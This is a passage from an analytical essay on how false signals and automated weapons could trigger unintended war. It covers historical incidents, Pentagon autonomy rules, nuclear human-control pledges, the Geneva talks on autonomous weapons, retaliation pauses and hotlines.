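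The nearest real case was a hoax that required only a telephone. On 28 November 2008, while gunmen from Pakistan were still attacking Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. American diplomats contacted the real minister, who denied making the call. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, which revealed the episode, later identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison.

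If *Dawn* was right, one prisoner deliberately caused a military alert between two nuclear powers with a false signal during a crisis. The case supports the first link of the chain and part of the third, since Pakistan prepared its forces but did not fire. It also shows how such a plan can fail, because the two governments could still communicate through a country both trusted enough to listen to.

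### Why wars by accident are rare

Many historians doubt that accidents cause wars. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that governments go to war because they choose to, even if the war turns out differently from what they expected. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars between states since 1816 that began because one side feared an imminent attack, and found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

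Even deadly mistakes usually do not lead to war. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq called the attack an error and apologised, and the United States did not retaliate. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. Pakistan's air defences tracked it, but the government protested instead of firing back. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, which made restraint easier.

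Leaders can usually wait before responding because one missile rarely destroys their ability to do so. They can ask what happened, demand an apology or choose a limited reprisal. Leaders who want a war can find a reason without a false alarm. In the model above, leaders can reduce *R* towards zero at any point, provided the decision reaches them.

This is a strong argument, but the historical record cannot rule out a small risk. If 100 serious crises had passed without an accidental war, the true risk could be as high as about 3% per crisis. Almost all the crises on record also moved at human speed. Johnson and Krabill write that officers at NORAD have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of a missile attack. People may also use the available time poorly. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, and Herbert Lin, a security researcher, argued in a 2020 essay that people under threat tend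 to rely on quick, intuitive judgements and may give too little weight to the deaths a nuclear response would cause.

Automation weakens the sceptics' argument most where it removes the decision to wait. The Indian missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, and India took two days to admit the mistake publicly. People in Pakistan could choose to hold fire during those two days, but a system programmed to retaliate against every incoming missile would have fired back before anyone in India had explained the launch.

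## Rules and safeguards proposed against triggered escalation

Pakistan had time to hold fire in 2022, and governments can try to give others the same chance. They can limit what weapons do without human involvement, promise not to interfere with each other's warning systems, require a pause before retaliation or make it easier to telephone the other side. Most of these measures address accidents or the laws of war rather than deliberate provocation. Few would stop anyone from changing a sensor's input, so they mainly affect what happens afterwards.

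### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons tells developers to test these weapons in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and to make any AI in them resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for input. Its controls must show operators the state of the system, information that the new shift on the USS Gettysburg lacked about its identification equipment. A weapon that needed senior approval must get it again if expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

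The tests address the second link, because they can expose a classifier's errors before an enemy does. The requirement for human judgment addresses the third. However, the directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover the software that filters missile warnings or the chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That change would bring much more of the detection chain under the directive, but a broad definition could also subject ordinary map software to a weapons review.

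The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats called it deliberately vague in 2016, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship under missile attack has much less time than a bomber crew choosing a target, but it also makes the standard easy to meet.

Officials told Congress's auditors that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to an October report described by Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects the auditors surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

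The rules are under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an updated directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. The memorandum could loosen or tighten the rules, because it directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires robust AI and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing it.

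The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* places this rule in section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. A crisis could begin and end within those 30 days, so the rule is a check on habitual waivers more than on a hasty one. For 2027, a draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which might help commands that use the same model learn from each other's near misses.

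### Promises about nuclear decisions

The United States has little law on AI and nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 states as US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Guidance issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 went further, forbidding agencies to remove a human from steps critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Including "informing" matters because a false warning can distort the decision before anyone gives an order.

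That guidance has apparently lapsed. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", and the public text of its replacement does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex might. There is no sign that the administration wants to automate a launch. The head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, a Senate defence bill for 2027 would ban using AI to decide a nuclear launch. The bill was still a proposal in June 2026.

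The best-known international promise is the statement by Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is not binding and does not include Russia. Shanahan points out that France, Britain and the United States had already committed, in a 2022 UN paper, to human control of both that decision and the actions critical to informing it. The first draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

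In 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that calls on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. Its disarmament committee approved the resolution in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The resolution is not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

All these promises protect the third link at its most dangerous point, the launch of a nuclear weapon. The main objection is that a president with full control could still act on false information. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed or could feed into them. He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little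 effort, and a president would at least know which claims to question, provided the people writing the assessment knew where their material came from.

The promises are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software setting may determine whether a person or a program makes the final decision, and a government can change that setting after the inspectors leave. Anduril's Altius drone poses the same problem on a small scale, since only policy keeps it from operating more autonomously. Even full access to the code would not show whether officers question the information on their screens. Neither side can safely rely on the other's promises, but they are still worth having because they give officials inside each government grounds to oppose a bad design.

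### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting them at a conference in Geneva in November.

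The proposal failed, and the conference extended the discussions for two years and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Whether that accord would be legally binding is undecided, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition in its headline, while the advocacy groups quoted by ABC News complained mostly about Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but also described the glass as half full or half empty.

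A binding treaty would break the third link where a machine would otherwise fire by itself, but it would do less where a person approves the machine's mistake. The Iron Dome crews of 2018 had only five seconds to decide, yet they could probably have met most definitions of human control. Countries that want such a treaty mainly want to prevent machines from killing people without anyone being accountable. That is a good reason to want one, but it is a different problem from a false missile track.

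### Leaving warning systems alone

An agreement between states not to interfere with each other's warning systems would address the first link directly. A 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war already does part of this. It requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date, but it does not forbid interference. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, did forbid interference with the satellites and other technical means that each side used to check compliance, which indirectly protected some warning satellites.

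Researchers have proposed that the United States, Russia and China promise not to break into each other's nuclear command and warning networks. Another proposal would keep spacecraft from entering a zone around another country's important satellites. Neither measure is in force among the three countries.

James Acton, a nuclear policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, explained in a 2018 article that such promises are difficult because some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An American warning satellite can detect a nuclear missile heading for the United States and can also help a regional defence shoot down a conventional missile aimed at an air base. An opponent fighting a conventional war would therefore have good military reasons to blind the satellite, and American officials might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

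If a satellite both warns of nuclear attack and helps to defeat conventional missiles, a ban on interfering with it would require an opponent to spare a sensor used against its own conventional missiles. Separate satellites for the two jobs would make the ban easier to observe, but they would be expensive, and commanders would be reluctant to ignore useful data from a satellite reserved for nuclear warning.

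Breaches would also be hard to prove. Spies who enter a warning network to learn how it works may use the same access as saboteurs planning to insert a false attack, and the victim may not want to reveal how it found the intruder. A ban among three governments would not stop a fourth, or a group of hackers, from provoking them. Against a third party, the old duty to report interference could be more useful than a ban. If Washington told Moscow about strange readings on American radars, both would have a reason to doubt the next alarm.

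### Searching for faults before a crisis

Governments can look for weaknesses in their own systems without anyone else's agreement. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews. These are broad, independent and periodic checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. They could help with the first two links, for example by finding a route from a training computer to a live display like the one test data took in 1979. The US Congress ordered a review of American systems in the defence act for fiscal year 2022.

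AI makes these reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or that tests can adequately validate them. Developers of advanced models generally know little about nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. Reviews held every few years could also miss faults introduced by software updates in between. Because the findings are mostly secret, reviews reassure the governments that order them far more than they reassure opponents.

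A second safeguard is to require confirmation by a different kind of sensor before a military uses force across a border. The American nuclear warning system has long worked roughly this way, but the Pentagon's directive does not require such confirmation for conventional weapons. If two independent sensors each detect 95% of real attacks, requiring both to agree would reduce detection to about 90% (0.95²) and nearly double the share of missed attacks. An enemy could also block the response entirely by jamming one sensor. Commanders would need a rule for what to do when a sensor stops working, and a provocateur could try to exploit that rule.

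### A pause before the response

The five-second trading halt that ended the worst of the 2010 market crash could be a model for a military pause. American regulators later adopted a standing rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A military pause might delay retaliation for a fixed period after an alert, unless an attack has visibly done damage. This would act on the third link and, if both sides adopted it, on the fourth. No public agreement between rival armed forces requires such a pause.

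The benefit depends on what is waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *F* the share of false alarms that a pause would expose, *C* the harm of responding to a false alarm and *D* the extra harm of waiting when the attack is real. Waiting is better when:

(1 − *p*)*FC* > *pD*

The table uses invented values and a *p* of 50%.

| Response | *F* | *C* | *D* | Harm avoided by waiting | Harm caused by waiting |
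|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching an interceptor, five-second pause | 10% | 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 25 |
| Shelling in retaliation, one-hour pause | 90% | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| The same retaliation, but the enemy exploits the pause | 90% | 10 | 20 | 4.5 | 10 |

The first two rows fit the events on the Gaza border, but the last is a harder case because an enemy who knows that the guns will not fire for an hour can use that time to destroy them.

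A compulsory pause meant to prevent escalation may lead a commander to fire before it begins. China's stock market had a similar problem in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the halt, and regulators then suspended it. A pause would also be harder to enforce between two hostile navies, because nobody has the power to halt both at once, as an exchange can with its traders.

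A pause could still work if it covered only attacks on the other side's territory, allowed interceptors to fire and let threatened forces move to safety. A senior commander would probably insist on being able to override it, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, which is also when a provocateur would want to act.

### Limits on automatic modes

A narrower rule would keep defensive weapons out of automatic mode in peacetime, so a person would have to approve each launch. This rule, too, addresses the third link. Armed forces can order it through their rules on the use of force, most of which are secret. No international agreement requires it.

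The rule might have limited value, because it would have lapsed before all five of the friendly-fire incidents described earlier. A limit can also fail through a misunderstanding, as with the Patriot batteries in 2003, when an order to get ready was taken as an order to fire. The rule would matter most in the tense days before a war, when a single launch could do the most political damage.

Armed forces have serious reasons to resist such limits. A radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. The missile arrives in about a minute and a half at 300 metres per second, but in 33 seconds at 850 metres per second, when a compulsory 30-second pause would leave the crew only three seconds to respond. If several missiles arrive at once, a crew that approves each shot separately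 may not get to the last one in time.

The Iraqi attack on USS Stark in 1987 shows why a navy would hesitate to accept a peacetime limit on automatic fire. The United States was not at war with Iraq, so such a limit would have applied. The ship had an automatic gun for shooting down missiles, but the crew had left it on standby. The gun might have missed even if it had been active.

The argument for automated defense does not extend to retaliation, which the United States had days to consider after the attack on the Stark. A sensible rule would let software defend a ship within seconds but prevent it from ordering an attack on the airfield the missile seemed to come from.

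### Telephoning the other side

Hotlines address the fourth link. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington and Beijing agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008. Hotlines help only when both sides use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. India and Pakistan also have a military hotline, but India did not use it promptly after it accidentally launched a missile in 2022.

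Even a prompt call may not convince the other side that a launch was an accident. Suppose a government calls after 90% of its accidental launches, and a real attacker would falsely claim an accident half the time. If an accident and an attack seemed equally likely before the call, the call raises the chance of an accident only to 64%. The caller can be more convincing by doing something that would undermine a real attack, such as ordering its aircraft home or telling the other side how to track the missile.

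Advance notice can prevent some alarms. The 1971 agreement requires notice of certain missile launches, and a 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan covers ballistic missile tests but not cruise missiles, the type that India launched by accident. A notice must also reach the people watching the radar, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data. The centre, which never opened, could have let each side check an alarm against the other's sensors.

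Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that countries extend this kind of arrangement to autonomous craft, with an agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet deal to prevent incidents at sea. Under that deal, the two navies agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and to discuss incidents regularly. A modern version could set out how an uncrewed vessel should behave near a foreign warship and whom to call when it does something strange. A government could still blame any deliberate provocation on faulty software, as it can now, but an agreed procedure would at least allow the other side to ask for the craft's records.

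These channels also need protection from people who try to trigger escalation. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 shows that a false message, like a false radar track, can create a crisis, and AI can now imitate a minister's voice convincingly. A hotline therefore needs a way to confirm who is calling, and the officers at each end need to use it often enough in calm periods to notice when something is wrong.
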